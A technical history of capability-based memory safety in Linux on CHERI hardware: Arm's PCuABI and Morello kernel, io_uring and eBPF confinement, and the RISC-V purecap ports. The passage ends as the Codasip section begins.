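A program gets memory from the kernel with `mmap`, releases it with `munmap`, changes its protection with `mprotect` and resizes or moves it with `mremap`. On ordinary Linux these calls take addresses, so any code in the process that knows or guesses a page's address can unmap the page or make it executable. Under PCuABI the caller must show authority over the memory.

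The specification calls a capability with that authority an owning capability. It has a permission bit named VMem, which the processor ignores but the kernel checks. `mmap` returns an owning capability, and an allocator can remove the VMem bit from every pointer it derives from that capability. Code that gets a block of heap memory can then read and write the block but cannot unmap it.

#### Reservations

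The bounds of an owning capability come from a reservation, a range of addresses that the kernel sets aside when a program creates a new mapping. If a program maps 64 KiB and later unmaps 16 KiB in the middle, ordinary Linux could place another library's next `mmap` in the gap. The first capability would still cover all 64 KiB, since nothing can shrink a capability that a program already holds, so its owner could read and write the other library's data. Reservations prevent this by keeping the gap empty until the program has unmapped the rest of the range. Brodsky and Kachhap state the aim as keeping unrelated owning capabilities from overlapping.

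A reservation never grows or shrinks. Its start and length must be representable in the compressed bounds format, so the kernel rounds large requests up and leaves the extra addresses unused. Long-running programs that punch many holes in large mappings will use up address space faster than on ordinary Linux, although the holes take no physical memory.

A mapping without a fixed end cannot have a reservation, so PCuABI rejects the `MAP_GROWSDOWN` flag, which programs use to request a region that grows like a stack.

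#### Permissions

`mmap` translates the requested page protection into capability permissions. Readable memory gets load permission, writable memory gets store permission, and executable memory gets execute permission. Private memory that is both readable and writable also gets permission to load and store other capabilities.

As on CheriBSD, a program that will need more access later has to state the maximum in advance. A just-in-time compiler, for instance, writes machine code into memory and then makes it executable, so it would use `PROT_MAX`:

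```c
p = mmap(NULL, len,
         PROT_READ | PROT_WRITE |
         PROT_MAX(PROT_READ | PROT_WRITE | PROT_EXEC),
         MAP_PRIVATE | MAP_ANONYMOUS, -1, 0);
```

The pages start out readable and writable, but the returned capability also has permission to execute. The processor checks page protection and capability permissions separately, and an access must pass both checks. So this program cannot execute the memory until it calls `mprotect`, which will succeed because `p` has execute permission. Without `PROT_MAX`, the `mprotect` call would fail with `EINVAL`. CheriBSD has a flag of the same name, and CTSRD-CHERI's *POSIX API changes* lists the dynamic linker as a typical user of it.

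PCuABI also adds a flag, `PROT_CAP_INVOKE`, that gives the returned capability permission for jumps that use a sealed pair of capabilities, one for code and one for data. Such jumps are one way to enter a compartment. The kernel sets this flag itself when it maps a new program and its linker.

#### Changing what is already mapped

`munmap` and `mprotect` require an owning capability that covers every page they affect. `mprotect` also requires the capability to have each permission the program requests.

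`mremap` needs an owning capability for the old range. If the mapping can be resized in place, the call returns the capability the program passed in. Otherwise, if the caller allows it, the kernel can move the mapping and create a new reservation. The returned capability then covers the new range but has no more permissions than the old one.

`mmap` can also change existing mappings. With the flag `MAP_FIXED`, the caller chooses the exact address, and ordinary Linux silently replaces whatever is there. Under PCuABI, if the address is a plain number without a valid tag, the call can only create a mapping in free space, and it fails if the new range would overlap an existing reservation. To replace memory inside a reservation, the program has to pass an owning capability for it, and gets that same capability back. The pages must also still be mapped, so a program cannot fill a hole it made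 earlier. A linker that reserves space for a library therefore has to keep the whole range mapped until it has put each part in place.

These are the main errors in the code by Brodsky and Kachhap. `ERESERVATION` is new, with the number 192.

| What the program does | Error |
|---|---|
| Calls `munmap` or `mprotect` with a pointer that has no VMem permission or does not cover the pages | `EINVAL` |
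| Asks `mprotect` for a permission the capability does not have | `EINVAL` |
| Asks `mmap` for more access than its own `PROT_MAX` allows | `EINVAL` |
| Passes an owning capability to `mmap` without `MAP_FIXED` | `EINVAL` |
| Uses `MAP_FIXED` with a plain address that overlaps a reservation | `ERESERVATION` |
| Calls `munmap` with an old capability whose reservation no longer exists | `ERESERVATION` |
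| Uses `MAP_FIXED` with an owning capability over pages it has already unmapped | `ENOMEM` |
| Requests `MAP_GROWSDOWN` | `EOPNOTSUPP` |

Most other calls that manage memory follow the same rules. `madvise` needs an owning capability, which makes sense because some kinds of advice discard a page's contents. `mlock`, which keeps pages in physical memory, and `msync`, which writes a mapped file back to disk, need one too. `mincore` is an exception. It only reports which pages are in physical memory, so it accepts any unsealed capability with permission to read, write or execute. The capability's bounds must cover at least one byte of the first page and one of the last.

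#### Shared memory

Memory that a program maps with `MAP_SHARED` can hold data but not capabilities. The kernel turns off tags for the mapping, and the capability that `mmap` returns has no permission to load or store other capabilities.

A capability is meaningful only in the address space it came from, but two processes can map the same shared memory. If one process stored a capability for addresses 0x5000 to 0x6000 there, the other could load it and gain access to whatever its own address space holds at those addresses, without having been granted that access. Shared mappings can also be backed by files, which don't store tags. A program that keeps pointers in shared memory therefore has to store something else, such as offsets from the start of the region. This applies even to related processes that map the region at the same address, where plain pointers work on ordinary Linux.

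The exception is `io_uring`, an interface that lets a program queue requests in memory it shares with the kernel. The requests contain pointers to the program's buffers, which the kernel could not use as capabilities without tags, so Tudor Cretu's patches allow tags in these queues. The problem of two address spaces does not arise, because the kernel uses the pointers on behalf of the program that wrote them. Kachhap's earlier code tied the permissions to whether a mapping was shared, which broke `io_uring`, so the later patches check whether the mapping allows tags.

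### The transitional version

Arm provided a transitional PCuABI so that researchers could begin building and running purecap software while the full specification was in review. Frascino described it as a "more stable subset" of the specification. His team had made it work with musl and glibc, the two most common C libraries for Linux, and had recently opened the code to outside contributors when he wrote in September 2022.

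The transitional ABI already had the new pointer size and structure layouts, but few of the restrictions. In January 2023, Brodsky described the support as mostly functional, with limited enforcement and a limited set of system calls. Until the patches of April 2024, `mmap` returned a capability derived directly from the user root, with bounds far wider than the mapping. The start-up capabilities were also too wide. Pete, a user of Arm's community forum, noticed that those for the program's code and data were effectively unbounded, and asked whether they should be limited to the loaded program.

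This mattered less for ordinary bugs than for deliberate attacks. The compiler still set bounds on local variables, and an allocator could still set them on each block it handed out, so a simple buffer overrun would fault. But code under an attacker's control could use system calls to get around the limits on its capabilities. The documentation of December 2022 said that sandboxes built from capabilities were "straightforward to escape" in this way.

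Arm designed the subset to be forward-compatible, so that programs written for it would keep working as the kernel added restrictions. This depended partly on the programs, because one that accessed memory outside its mapping, or called `mprotect` through a pointer without the proper authority, might run on the transitional kernel and fail later. Brodsky dropped the transitional label in April 2024, when he judged the implementation "fairly close" to the full specification. One remaining difference was that system calls that act on another process, such as `process_madvise`, generally did not check the capabilities they received.

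### What the ABI leaves unprotected

PCuABI does not provide temporal safety. Reservations delay the reuse of addresses while part of a mapping remains, but once a program has unmapped all of it, the kernel can give the same addresses to a new mapping. The ABI does not include revocation, which is needed to find and invalidate the old capabilities, so a leftover pointer can read and write the new memory. If that pointer is an owning capability and its bounds fall inside the new reservation, it would even pass the checks for `munmap`.

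The ABI also does not divide a program into compartments. It supplies some of the parts, such as the sealing capability and the flag for compartment jumps. But a system call like `open` takes a file name and acts with the rights of the whole process, so code confined to a few kilobytes of memory could still open the user's files unless some other mechanism stopped it from making the call. Confined code could also escape through `ptrace`, by forking a child process and using it to access the parent's whole address space. Brodsky's documentation listed this as a limitation until April 2024, when an update removed `ptrace` from the list because the behaviour was a design decision that Arm did not expect to change.

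The ABI also does not cover the kernel's own pointers, because it defines only what crosses the boundary between user space and the kernel. Arm's kernel kept these pointers as 64-bit integers, which Brodsky attributed to the effort of converting the kernel to purecap. An overrun in a driver can therefore still corrupt the data of a program that follows every rule of PCuABI.

### A second architecture

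The specification covered only Morello, the one CHERI architecture that Linux supported when Arm wrote it. In principle, much of it applies to other CHERI architectures. The rules about reservations, owning capabilities and access through the caller's pointer do not depend on Arm's instruction set, and Brodsky and Kachhap put most of the code for them in parts of the kernel that all architectures share.

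Codasip's purecap kernel for RISC-V was the first port to another architecture. Its code became public towards the end of 2025, and The Capable Hub confirms that it uses the purecap user ABI. Programs therefore exchange pointers with it in broadly the same way as on Morello, although the kernel's internals are quite different. Kernel and user pointers are the same size, so the port no longer needs a special wide type for user pointers.

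A port to another architecture has to replace the ABI's Arm-specific details. The start-up rules name Morello registers, and a signal frame has to match the processor's registers. Some permissions exist only on Morello, such as Executive, which distinguishes two modes in which a program can run, each with its own stack pointer and default capability. The April 2024 patches already kept such permissions in a separate Arm file, where another architecture can substitute its own. The CHERI Alliance considers the Morello definitions technically mature, but says in its roadmap that RISC-V needs "similar specification work" of its own, which can build on them.

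## 2020 to 2025: Arm's Morello Linux

Arm's engineers built PCuABI into a kernel whose own pointers stayed 64-bit integers. By September 2022 this kernel could run purecap programs, though Frascino told other kernel developers that his team had taken some shortcuts to reach this point quickly. The kernel accepted capabilities from programs but used only their addresses to access memory, so it ignored their bounds. Arm fixed this in the autumn of 2023, after spending a year finding every place where kernel code accesses a program's memory.

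### Two kinds of pointer in one kernel

On ordinary Linux, a pointer to kernel memory and a pointer to a program's memory look the same to the compiler. In Arm's kernel they differ in size, and neither type can stand in for the other. The kernel documentation that Brodsky wrote in January 2023 lists how the main types change:

| Type in the kernel | Ordinary ABI | PCuABI | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
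| `void *`, `uintptr_t` | 64-bit integer | 64-bit integer | The kernel's own pointers |
| `void __user *` | 64-bit integer | Capability | Pointers supplied by programs |
| `user_uintptr_t` | 64-bit integer | Capability | An argument that may be a number or a user pointer |
| `ptraddr_t` | 64-bit integer | 64-bit integer | An address used only as a number |

`user_uintptr_t` is the kind of new integer type Brodsky suggested in 2020. It suits the third argument of `ioctl`, whose meaning depends on the command. In arithmetic it behaves like a 64-bit integer, so most existing code that adds to it or compares it still works.

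Some common kernel coding patterns do not work when user pointers are capabilities. Linux functions often return either a pointer or an error number encoded as a pointer, and the usual macro for telling them apart does not accept a capability, so user pointers need their own version. The compiler also cannot parse the redefined `__user` annotation in pointers to pointers, so developers must write those declarations twice, once for each ABI. According to Brodsky, this is rarely necessary in drivers.

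Converting a number to a user pointer needs more care, because someone has to decide what authority the new capability should have. Arm replaced plain casts with a set of helper functions, which Brodsky describes in the kernel's guide to user pointers:

| Function | Input | Authority of the result |
|---|---|---|
| `as_user_ptr()` | Any integer, such as an error code | None |
| `compat_ptr()` | A pointer from an ordinary 64-bit program | Derived from that program's default capability |
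| `make_user_ptr_for_read_uaccess()` and its write and read-write versions | An address and length that the kernel chose | The requested access to roughly that range |
| `uaddr_to_user_ptr()` | An address that a program passed as a plain number | The whole user address space |

The last function is the weak point because it gives the kernel more authority than the program has shown it holds. Brodsky calls it a stopgap for drivers whose structures still hold 64-bit pointers. Developers can make it return an invalid capability during testing to expose code that still depends on it.

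### Copying to and from programs

The ordinary copy functions drop tags, so if a program passes a structure that contains a pointer, `copy_from_user` copies all the bits but leaves the kernel with an invalid capability. Code that needs the pointer has to call `copy_from_user_with_ptr` instead, so Arm's engineers had to find each structure that contains a pointer. These included `iovec`, which holds a buffer's address and length and is used by many calls, and the request structure for USB devices. Using the ordinary function by mistake breaks the call but does not open a security hole.

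On 26 October 2023, Brodsky posted the patches that made the copy functions access memory through the program's capability. They also covered `get_user` and `put_user`, which transfer single values. From then on, the processor checked the capability's bounds and permissions as part of each of these accesses, and the program received `EFAULT` if a check failed.

The change revealed mistakes that ordinary systems had tolerated. The function that measures the length of a string in program memory could read past the pointer's bounds, so Brodsky rewrote it for PCuABI. In a few other places, including code for disks, terminals and system-call filters, the kernel lost the capability before it reached the copy function, though Brodsky found "surprisingly few of those". Bugs in the Linux Test Project (LTP), a widely used suite of kernel tests, made its system-call tests fail, and he sent fixes to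 its maintainers. He expected the checks to find more bugs in low-level libraries, because most existing tools cannot check the kernel's accesses this precisely.

Akram Ahmad of Arm later wrote tests that check whether the kernel still enforces these limits. They cover the copy functions, `readv` and `writev`, and futexes, which are small integers in memory that threads use for locking.

### Access through the kernel's own mappings

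The copy functions do not cover buffers that the kernel reaches with `get_user_pages` and its own mapping, or transfers in which a device writes to the buffer directly, with no processor instruction touching it.

In August 2023, Luca Vizzarro of Arm added explicit checks to the main code paths of this kind. The check tests the capability's tag, bounds and permissions without using it to access memory. In simplified form, the USB code now does this before a device writes into a program's buffer:

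```c
if (!check_user_ptr_write(buf, len))
        return -EFAULT;
```

When data goes the other way, the code checks for read permission instead. The checks require permission for plain data only, because Brodsky's design assumes that data copied through a kernel mapping contains no capabilities.

Futexes needed an explicit check for a different reason. The kernel does access a futex through the program's capability, so the processor faults on a bad pointer. But the futex code treated every fault as a missing page, so the kernel would make the page available, retry, fault again and loop forever. Vizzarro's check makes the operation fail on the first attempt.

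When Brodsky ran the tests for `liburing`, the standard library for Linux's `io_uring` interface, several failed with `EFAULT` because the library cast pointers in ways that destroyed the capabilities. All the tests passed after he corrected the casts.

Explicit checks are weaker than the processor's own checks, because a developer has to remember to add each one and nothing faults if one is missing. Arm covered the core kernel and the drivers it supported under PCuABI, but not every driver in Linux. In the driver for NVMe, the usual connection for solid-state disks in servers, Vizzarro left only a note that a buffer address should become a user pointer.

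### Saving registers and tags

When the kernel switches from one program to another, it saves the first program's registers in memory and loads the second program's. Saving only 64 bits of each register, as on ordinary Arm systems, would destroy every pointer the program held in them, so Morello Linux has to save full capabilities with their tags. It also has to save registers that ordinary Arm processors lack, such as the default capability and the separate stack pointer for Morello's Restricted mode.

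The kernel sometimes copies these saved registers, for instance into a signal frame. Arm first used a special copy routine for this, which Brodsky removed in 2023 once the kernel's ordinary memory copy preserved tags.

Other parts of Linux treat a page as if it held only bytes. Kernel Samepage Merging saves memory by finding pages with identical contents and keeping one copy. It compares the data but not the tags, so it could merge a page that holds a valid capability with one that holds the same bits as plain data. Depending on which copy was kept, the program with the plain data would gain a capability or the other program would lose one. Arm turned the feature off in its configuration and, in case someone turned it back on, made the page comparison always report a difference.

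Debugging tools were also incomplete. In April 2024, Brodsky said that core dumps, the memory snapshots Linux saves when a program crashes, lacked tags. Under PCuABI, the profiler `perf` could not record the chain of function calls that led to a sample.

### Running ordinary 64-bit programs

Arm reused the COMPAT layer to run ordinary 64-bit programs, so a PCuABI kernel cannot run 32-bit programs. The layer converts each pointer to a capability and rearranges any structure that contains pointers.

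Interfaces that store pointers in 64-bit fields take the most work to convert. Linux had no COMPAT code for these because 32-bit and 64-bit programs used the same layout, so Arm had to write it from scratch. Converting `bpf`, for example, added more than 1,500 lines. Zachary Leaf of Arm, who wrote the conversion, had to handle subcommands with nested options, some of which return structures to the program that need converting back.

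Purecap programs cannot use every old system call either. `brk`, the traditional way to extend a program's heap, fails with a "not implemented" error, so these programs have to use `mmap`.

### io_uring: pointers in shared memory

`io_uring` needed nearly all of these techniques at once. It lets a program perform many input and output operations without a system call for each. The program writes requests into one queue in shared memory, and the kernel writes results into another. A request usually contains a pointer to a buffer. It also has a `user_data` field, which the kernel returns with the result so that the program can tell which request has finished. Programs often put a pointer there as well.

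Tudor Cretu of Arm posted the first patches for it in autumn 2022. Making room for capabilities doubled the size of every entry, as Cretu notes:

| Entry | Ordinary size | PCuABI size |
|---|---|---|
| Request | 64 bytes | 128 bytes |
| Request with the large-entry option | 128 bytes | 256 bytes |
| Result | 16 bytes | 32 bytes |
| Result with the large-entry option | 32 bytes | 64 bytes |

The operation that changes a waiting request used a shortcut that doesn't work with the new sizes. It took its new `user_data` from the file offset field, which in an ordinary request shares the same 8 bytes with a second address. Under PCuABI the offset is still 8 bytes, too small for a capability, so Cretu made the operation read the second address field instead.

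Ordinary 64-bit programs still use the old layout, so the kernel needs a second definition of each structure that may contain a pointer, and it has to choose the right definition whenever it reads a request or writes a result. The third version of Cretu's patches added about 1,000 lines across 28 files.

#### Letting shared memory hold tags

PCuABI normally keeps tags out of shared memory, so the `io_uring` queues needed an exception. Morello's page tables contain bits that determine whether code may load or store tags on a page. Cretu added two flags, `VM_READ_CAPS` and `VM_WRITE_CAPS`, which the kernel attaches to a mapping and uses to set those bits. Private program memory gets both flags by default, and the kernel also gives them to the `io_uring` queues. A program can see the flags in the file where Linux reports its mappings, but it cannot request them, so it cannot use them to pass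 capabilities to another program.

Suppose a purecap program wants to read a file into a buffer that it has registered with `io_uring`. Registration lets the kernel find the buffer's pages once and reuse them for many requests. The program later submits a request to read 4,096 bytes, but the capability in the request covers only 64 bytes of the buffer:

1. The program stores the request in the shared queue. The mapping allows tags, so the capability stays valid.
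2. The kernel reads the request and checks that the range lies inside the registered buffer. It does, because the buffer is large enough.
3. The kernel checks the capability itself with `check_user_ptr_write`. The request asks for 4,096 bytes and the capability allows 64, so the operation fails with `EFAULT` before any data moves.

Vizzarro put this check where a request uses the buffer rather than where the program registers it. A program can therefore give one of its components a capability for a small piece of a large registered buffer, and the kernel will restrict that component's requests to that piece.

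#### Keeping up with Linux

Cretu reported that every LTP test for `io_uring` passed in both purecap and ordinary programs. He said those tests cover only basic operations, so he also worked through the tests and examples that come with `liburing`.

Linux developers also kept changing the `io_uring` interface. Linux 6.5 let a program supply its own memory for the queues, which added a pointer to the setup structure. When Arm moved its kernel to version 6.7, Brodsky had to add another structure conversion and a capability check, and changed more than a hundred lines in `io_uring`'s main source file. Arm would face similar work with each new version, for every interface it had converted. The CHERI Alliance calls the annotations and translation layer of a hybrid kernel "a noticeable development and maintenance burden", and would prefer not to need hybrid kernels.

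### What the hybrid kernel protects

Arm's kernel protects purecap programs well, at least in the interfaces that Arm converted. It does much less for itself:

| Mistake | Result on Arm's hybrid kernel |
|---|---|
| A purecap program writes past the end of a heap or stack buffer | The processor stops the program |
| A purecap program asks `read` for more data than its buffer can hold | The kernel does not write past the buffer |
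| A purecap program passes a buffer to a driver as a 64-bit number | The kernel can write anywhere in that program's writable memory |
| An ordinary 64-bit program overruns a buffer | The program corrupts its own memory, as on ordinary Linux |
| A kernel driver overruns one of its own buffers | The driver corrupts nearby kernel memory |
| Kernel code uses an object after freeing it | The code reads or changes whatever now occupies that memory |

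The processor checks every access, using the default capability for integer pointers. In Arm's kernel, that capability covers everything, so kernel bugs go unnoticed. Leaf described both it and the corresponding capability for code as "completely unrestricted".

A driver might allocate 64 bytes for a message and then copy in 80 because a device reported the wrong length. The extra 16 bytes land in the next object on the kernel's heap. If that object holds a function pointer, an attacker who controls the message can choose where the kernel jumps. The function pointer is an ordinary integer, so it has no tag for the overwrite to clear. In a purecap kernel, the copy would fault at byte 65.

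The hybrid design does give the kernel one additional defence. On ordinary Linux, if a kernel function doesn't check that an address belongs to the calling program, the program can pass a kernel address and make the function overwrite kernel memory. A purecap program has no capability that reaches kernel memory, because all its memory capabilities derive from a root limited to the user part of the address space, so the same store would fault on Arm's kernel. This defence works only when the kernel uses the program's pointer to make the access.

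In its documentation, Arm described Morello support in Linux as experimental and did not guarantee that the implementation was secure.

### The proposal to confine eBPF

In April 2024, Leaf proposed a way to protect the hybrid kernel from eBPF programs, which are small programs that users load into the Linux kernel, for example to filter network packets or trace system activity. Before a program is accepted, the kernel's verifier examines every path through it and rejects it if it could access forbidden memory. The kernel can then compile the program to machine code, which runs with no further checks on its memory accesses.

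This makes any mistake in the verifier dangerous. Leaf listed 29 published vulnerabilities, many of which let an attacker read and write arbitrary kernel memory. The major Linux distributions responded by turning off eBPF for unprivileged users by default.

Leaf's idea relied on the default capability. Compiled eBPF code uses ordinary integer pointers, so the processor checks all its accesses against that capability. If the kernel narrows the capability before it starts the eBPF program, the program cannot get out, whatever the verifier missed. The switch relies on Morello's Executive and Restricted modes:

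1. The compiled code saves the kernel's registers on the kernel stack.
2. A kernel function sets up the registers for Restricted mode, with a narrower default capability and a separate stack.
3. The kernel jumps into the eBPF program through a sealed capability that covers only the program's code. The jump also switches the processor to Restricted mode.
4. The program runs. The general registers no longer hold any kernel values, which it might otherwise have read.
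5. The program returns through another sealed capability, which the kernel prepared in advance. This switches the processor back to Executive mode.

If the eBPF program tries to reach memory outside the compartment, the processor raises a fault and the kernel kills the thread. The kernel cannot safely continue the thread, because the program may already have changed kernel data.

Leaf built a working prototype on Linux 6.7 and ran it on a Morello board. The prototype's bounds were loose because the default capability covered the entire region where the kernel places compiled eBPF programs, which also holds other data. Leaf planned either a separate area for eBPF or a compartment for each program. He had not measured the effect on speed.

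The prototype also could not run most useful eBPF programs, because they depend on helpers, which are approved kernel functions for jobs such as printing a message or looking up data. The helpers lie outside the compartment, and the prototype had no way to call them. When a program in Leaf's test called the print helper, the processor faulted at the helper's first instruction.

Adding a way to call helpers is feasible, but Leaf could not solve the problem of malicious eBPF programs misusing them. A helper has to run with the kernel's full authority, and it receives its pointers from the eBPF program as plain integers. For example, `bpf_strtol` reads text at one address, converts it to a number and stores the number at another. A malicious program that got past the verifier could supply any two addresses and use the helper to read and write kernel memory outside the program's compartment.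 `bpf_strncmp`, which compares two strings, could help an attacker search kernel memory for known text.

This is the confused deputy problem again, between two pieces of code inside the kernel. PCuABI solves it at the system-call boundary by requiring the caller to supply a capability, but an eBPF program can pass only an integer. The kernel would have to filter the arguments of each helper, which Leaf thought "particularly difficult", or stop confined programs from calling the most powerful helpers.

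Leaf considered a purecap kernel with purecap eBPF the strongest and most straightforward solution, but one that would take a great deal of work to build. A purecap kernel would also make it easier to stop the reverse attack, in which an attacker uses a bug elsewhere in the kernel to jump into data inside a compiled eBPF program and execute it as code. Under the hybrid design, Arm would have to put the rest of the kernel in a second compartment, and the kernel's memory is too scattered for Morello's bounds to describe easily. Leaf left these problems to "anyone continuing this work".

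### Programs and libraries

Arm offered two sets of software to run on the kernel. The smaller uses BusyBox, a single program that provides the basic Unix commands. The larger is Debian, a full Linux distribution. The CHERI Alliance notes that Debian still consists of ordinary 64-bit Arm programs. Users can compile simple purecap programs and run them alongside it.

Morello is convenient for experiments because a developer can keep the usual shell, editor and compiler. According to the Morello Project, the minimum requirement is an existing 64-bit Arm distribution with a kernel that supports the Morello ABI. But most of the software on such a machine gains no protection from CHERI, so an attacker can exploit a buffer overrun in the shell or package manager as on any other Linux system.

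The Morello Project's introductory example is an ordinary C program. The developer only has to compile it as purecap code for Morello and link it with a Morello version of a C library. The LLVM compiler works with musl, and GCC works with glibc. Arm's team started with musl because it let them build a purecap environment before GCC supported Morello.

Compiler support also limits how far the purecap environment can grow. Many distributions need GCC to build glibc, and almost all their other software uses glibc. Arm produced a version of GCC for Morello, but the CHERI Alliance could not tell how mature it was or who would maintain it. Without GCC, someone would have to build a complete glibc-based distribution with LLVM alone.

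Purecap software extended beyond small examples. In 2024 Joshua Lant compiled the tools for WireGuard, a virtual private network built into Linux, along with purecap versions of `iptables`, `nftables`, `ping` and the libraries they need. WireGuard's own test script ran to completion, although Lant had not yet tried two of the tools it uses, `ncat` and `iperf3`, as purecap programs. Most of the kernel changes just turned on options. However, some firewall commands failed until Lant fixed a mismatch between the kernel and `iptables`, which used different sizes for the same structure because of the alignment that capabilities require.

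Developers without a Morello board can use Arm's instruction emulator to run individual purecap programs on ordinary 64-bit Arm machines, including Amazon's Graviton servers. Running a Morello kernel requires a board or a full-system emulator.

### Releases and supported features

Arm supported PCuABI in only one fixed kernel configuration. Brodsky warned in the April 2024 documentation that turning on other options could stop the kernel from compiling or cause runtime errors. The configuration was fairly broad for a research system, with networking and firewalls, the ext4 and NFS file systems, SELinux access controls, and the control groups and user namespaces on which Linux containers rely.

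The supported Morello kernel did not include KVM, the part of Linux that runs virtual machines. A hypervisor for Morello would have to save and restore a guest's capability registers as well as its ordinary ones. The kernel had drivers for virtual disks and network cards, so it could run in an emulator. It had no NVMe driver, which left SATA and USB for physical disks.

Arm used Linux 6.1 as the base for its `io_uring` work in early 2023, and began testing its changes on 6.7 before that version was final. The Capable Hub's *Linux* (2026) lists 1.8.1, dated 26 April 2024, as the latest Morello release. That release uses Linux 6.7, which had come out less than four months earlier.

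Arm's kernel then fell behind new Linux releases. The main Morello branch received changes as late as 22 October 2025, but it still used Linux 6.7. That version was 21 months old by then and was not one of the long-term versions that keep receiving security fixes. In late January 2026, the Capable Hub listed nothing newer for Morello. Codasip's RISC-V kernel had already moved to Linux 6.18, less than two months after that version's release.

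## 2022 to 2026: kernels in which every pointer is a capability

Three groups have built Linux kernels whose own pointers are capabilities, all for RISC-V. One port is for small processors without memory-management hardware. Another came from Huawei and the German research organisation Fraunhofer. The third, from Codasip, has become the main line of development.

Accounts differ on which CHERI port of Linux came first. According to Edge's report of Shaw's talk, Huawei made a proof of concept and the Morello project followed. In *Cherifying Linux* (2024), Wang, Kasatkin and colleagues say they believe the Huawei port was the first successful port of a full Linux system to CHERI hardware. Huawei may have started earlier in private, but Arm's work was public first. Brodsky presented Arm's design choices in August 2020, while Dmitry Kasatkin, one of the Huawei port's developers, announced that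 port's code on 28 September 2022. By then Arm's hybrid kernel could run purecap programs.

Huawei's purecap kernel is probably the oldest, although Kasatkin did not say whether the September 2022 code already included it. The port for small processors uses Linux 6.1, which came out in December 2022, and its developers date their code to 2023. The paper on that port appeared in February 2024, two months before Huawei's.

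### Linux without a memory-management unit

Most computers that run Linux have a memory-management unit (MMU), which translates programs' addresses into physical ones and keeps each program out of the others' memory. Some embedded processors have no MMU, and some designers of real-time systems leave theirs off because it makes timing harder to predict. Linux can be built for such machines, but it then offers no memory protection between programs.

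In *Case Study*, Almatary, Mazzinghi and Watson (2024) used CHERI to supply the missing protection. They compiled Linux 6.1, a small C library, a dynamic linker and the BusyBox commands as purecap code. When the kernel starts, its assembly code derives a capability for each global function and variable from the wide capabilities that the hardware provides. It stores the derived capabilities in a table and then jumps into C code, where every pointer is a capability.

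The kernel loads each program into its own block of memory and starts it with two capabilities, one for the program's loaded code and data and one for its stack. The program's start-up code derives all its other pointers from these two, so the program cannot reach another program's memory. If the program needs more memory, `mmap` returns a capability limited to the new block and to the requested permissions. Ordinary Linux without an MMU ignores those permissions.

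This gives much finer protection than an MMU, which works in 4 KiB pages. But it doesn't replace address translation, so programs on this kernel still have no virtual memory.

#### Modules in compartments

Almatary and colleagues also separated parts of the kernel from each other, which an MMU does not do even on a large server. Purecap code alone would stop a buggy driver from overrunning its buffer, but the resulting fault could still bring down the whole system. They therefore put loadable kernel modules, usually device drivers, into compartments, using the CompartOS model that Almatary had developed for smaller embedded systems.

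A compiler option makes each module find its functions and variables through its own capability table instead of the kernel's. When a module calls a function in the kernel or in another module, the call works like this:

1. The module looks up the function in its table and finds a capability for a trampoline, a short piece of read-only code that handles the switch.
2. The trampoline saves the module's registers, then installs the target's capability table and compartment number.
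3. It jumps to the function through a capability that the target has provided. It can also restrict how much of the stack the function may use.
4. When the function returns, the trampoline restores the module's registers, table and compartment number.

Pointer arguments are capabilities, so a module cannot pass one that makes a kernel function write to an address the module itself has no right to use. Leaf could not get this protection for eBPF helpers on Arm's hybrid kernel, because compiled eBPF programs pass plain integers. A module could still misuse a function that acts on something other than the memory its arguments point to.

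#### What the port showed

The finished system ran a shell and all the BusyBox utilities, and could load simple modules into compartments. BusyBox itself needed only 11 added lines. The kernel needed more:

| Kind of change in the kernel | Lines added | Lines removed |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up, traps and other low-level code | 1,926 | 893 |
| System calls | 553 | 543 |
| Module compartments | 468 | 28 |
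| Integers used as pointers | 324 | 280 |
| Padding, string functions and other changes | 46 | 36 |
| Capabilities made from plain addresses | 26 | 13 |
| Build system | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 3,346 | 1,796 |

The total is small partly because Almatary and colleagues turned on few kernel features and had not yet tried others, such as networking. They ran everything in the QEMU emulator to check that it worked, so they have no speed results. They had not yet tested the kernel against known Linux vulnerabilities, and the port has no temporal safety.

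Almatary and colleagues list memory allocators among the code that has to change, because an allocator must put bounds on each block it hands out, but their line counts also include no changes to the kernel's own allocators. They may have counted those changes under another heading. If they didn't make them, a pointer to a small object on the kernel's heap would have the bounds of some larger region, and an overrun into the next object would go undetected. That would undercut their claim of "complete spatial memory safety" for the kernel.

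### The Huawei and Fraunhofer port

Huawei and Fraunhofer worked on Linux for larger RISC-V processors with an MMU. In his announcement, Kasatkin thanked Cambridge University for its support and said CHERI processors were available only as experimental designs on reconfigurable chips.

Wang and colleagues set out to catalogue the coding patterns that cause trouble in such a port and how to fix them, because little had been published on this since CheriBSD. They also measured the effect on speed. *Exploring CHERI, RISC-V Linux Ecosystem*, by the embedded-software company The Good Penguin, describes the main changes. The team modified the core kernel, its memory management, the RISC-V start-up code and some drivers. It also corrected places where the kernel read or wrote past the end of an object, often only because of a compiler optimisation. Outside the kernel, it changed the program loader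 to handle purecap programs.

In June 2025, The Good Penguin rebuilt the port and booted it in QEMU as Linux 5.15.48. The build needed only one fix, a newer version number for one package. The company chose a hybrid kernel with purecap programs and glibc.

#### The objection

The CHERI Alliance accepts the Huawei port as a proof of concept but ruled it out as a basis for CHERI Linux, for what it calls "serious policy and technical reasons". The technical objection is that the kernel and its programs often rebuild capabilities from integers without setting proper bounds. The Alliance's example is `mmap`. In outline, the arrangement it describes works like this:

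```c
/* Inside the program's C library */
addr = mmap_system_call(len);          /* the kernel returns a number */
p = make_capability(wide_cap, addr);   /* the library makes a pointer */
p = set_bounds(p, len);
```

The pointer `p` has the right bounds, so an accidental overrun through it would still fault. But a new capability cannot reach further than its parent, so the program has to hold `wide_cap`, which covers every address `mmap` might return. An attacker who takes control of the program's code could use `wide_cap` to make a pointer to any of that memory. The shim that Brodsky described in 2020 has the same weakness, because in both designs the limits hold only if the program applies them.

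Rebuilding pointers inside the kernel weakens protection more directly. If a function converts a pointer to a 64-byte buffer into an integer, then rebuilds the pointer from a capability with wider bounds, the processor will no longer catch an overrun of that buffer.

The Alliance concludes that the port's protections are "ineffectual". That seems right for attackers who control a program, but probably too strong for ordinary overruns through pointers that have not been rebuilt. The remaining protection depends on how often pointers are rebuilt, which the Alliance does not report.

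The critics were also comparing it with their own work. *CHERI Roadmap for Linux*, by Randal, Almatary and colleagues, calls the MMU-less port "more robust" and recommends Arm's Morello Linux as the baseline for further work. Almatary and Watson helped build the MMU-less port, and they co-wrote the roadmap with a group that includes Brodsky and Frascino of Arm and Shaw of Codasip. Still, the critics' point about `mmap` is specific, and anyone can check it in the published code.

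### Codasip's RISC-V kernel

Codasip followed the route that the roadmap recommends and started from Arm's hybrid kernel.

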